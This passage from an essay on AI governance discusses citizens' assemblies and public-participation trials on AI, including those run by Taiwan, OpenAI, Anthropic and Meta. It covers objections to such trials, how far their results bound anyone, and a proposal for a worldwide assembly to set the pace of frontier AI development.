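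Himmelreich's objection about the burden of participation is strongest against open meetings, where retired people and lobbyists can spend more time than everyone else. Choosing participants by lottery, paying them and providing childcare would meet much of it. His objection about duplication is less persuasive because legislatures aren't keeping up, and the United States still has no federal law on frontier models comparable to California's. But a citizens' panel can't pass one either, so he is right that panels should strengthen elected institutions and not compete with them. Panels may make immoral choices, but so do voters, and courts can overturn some of those choices. His argument about legitimacy is hard to sustain for a welfare system that people can't avoid.

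*Power to the People?* (2022) is more favorable to participation but agrees that some decisions belong to democratic institutions and the law. It also warns that sponsors can use participation to claim legitimacy, as colonial rulers did when they took over traditional assemblies. The company trials can be criticized on these grounds because the companies asked participants how models should behave, not whether to build more powerful ones. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that collective control must include a system's objectives and infrastructure.

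Defenders can reply that even a limited trial gives outsiders evidence to use against its sponsor. Anthropic and OpenAI both published the data from their trials, so critics can compare what people asked for with what the companies did. A sponsor that wanted only good publicity would have done better to keep the data private.

### How far the trials bound anyone

None of these trials legally obliged anyone to adopt the results. The table ranks them by how much they seem to have changed a rule that somebody had to follow. The 2026 panels in Brussels and at EU level are too recent to include.

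| Trial | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people chosen by lottery | Parliament passed a law with similar measures |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI clarified one rule and refused or postponed two other changes |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Anthropic trained a research model and later gave Claude one of the principles |
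| Meta's AI forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Meta received advice |
| Belgium's panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lottery | Policymakers received advice |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams | OpenAI received prototypes |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | 5,734 people in Britain | Nothing, as it was only an experiment |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that AI companies have explored democratic governance of their models but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

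A sponsor's promise would help but may not be enough. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's citizens' climate convention "without filter", then rejected some of them. Ireland used a stronger method, a binding referendum, which parliament called in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the abortion law.

Few rules for AI would justify a referendum, but a legislature could require a regulator to respond publicly to each of a citizens' assembly's recommendations within three months. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. These tasks suit an assembly because they require judgement about values and are not too urgent for several weekends of discussion.

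### A worldwide assembly

Citizens' Track on AI is now campaigning for the UN's talks on AI governance to include community assemblies and global deliberation. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of developers and governments, to help set the speed of AI development. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister when Taiwan held its assembly.

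Landemore and Tang's argument depends on their view that AI developers are like hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will chase a hare if they expect someone else to leave. This differs from the earlier example of two freight companies, where each gained by dropping its managers whatever the other did. Developers in the hunters' position need reassurance more than punishment. Independent evaluators could check whether each developer was keeping to the agreed pace, and the assembly would be a judge that all of them could trust.

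This could work if every developer really prefers a shared slowdown to winning. A developer that expects a permanent lead would rather win, and an assembly couldn't change its mind with reassurance alone. China's government would also have to accept a panel whose members it hadn't chosen.

Choosing an assembly's members by worldwide lottery would at least give people outside the countries that build frontier models a say in how fast those models improve, though the US Congress would be free to ignore the assembly. If its membership matched the world's population, an assembly of 1,000 people would have about 42 Americans and seven Kenyans.
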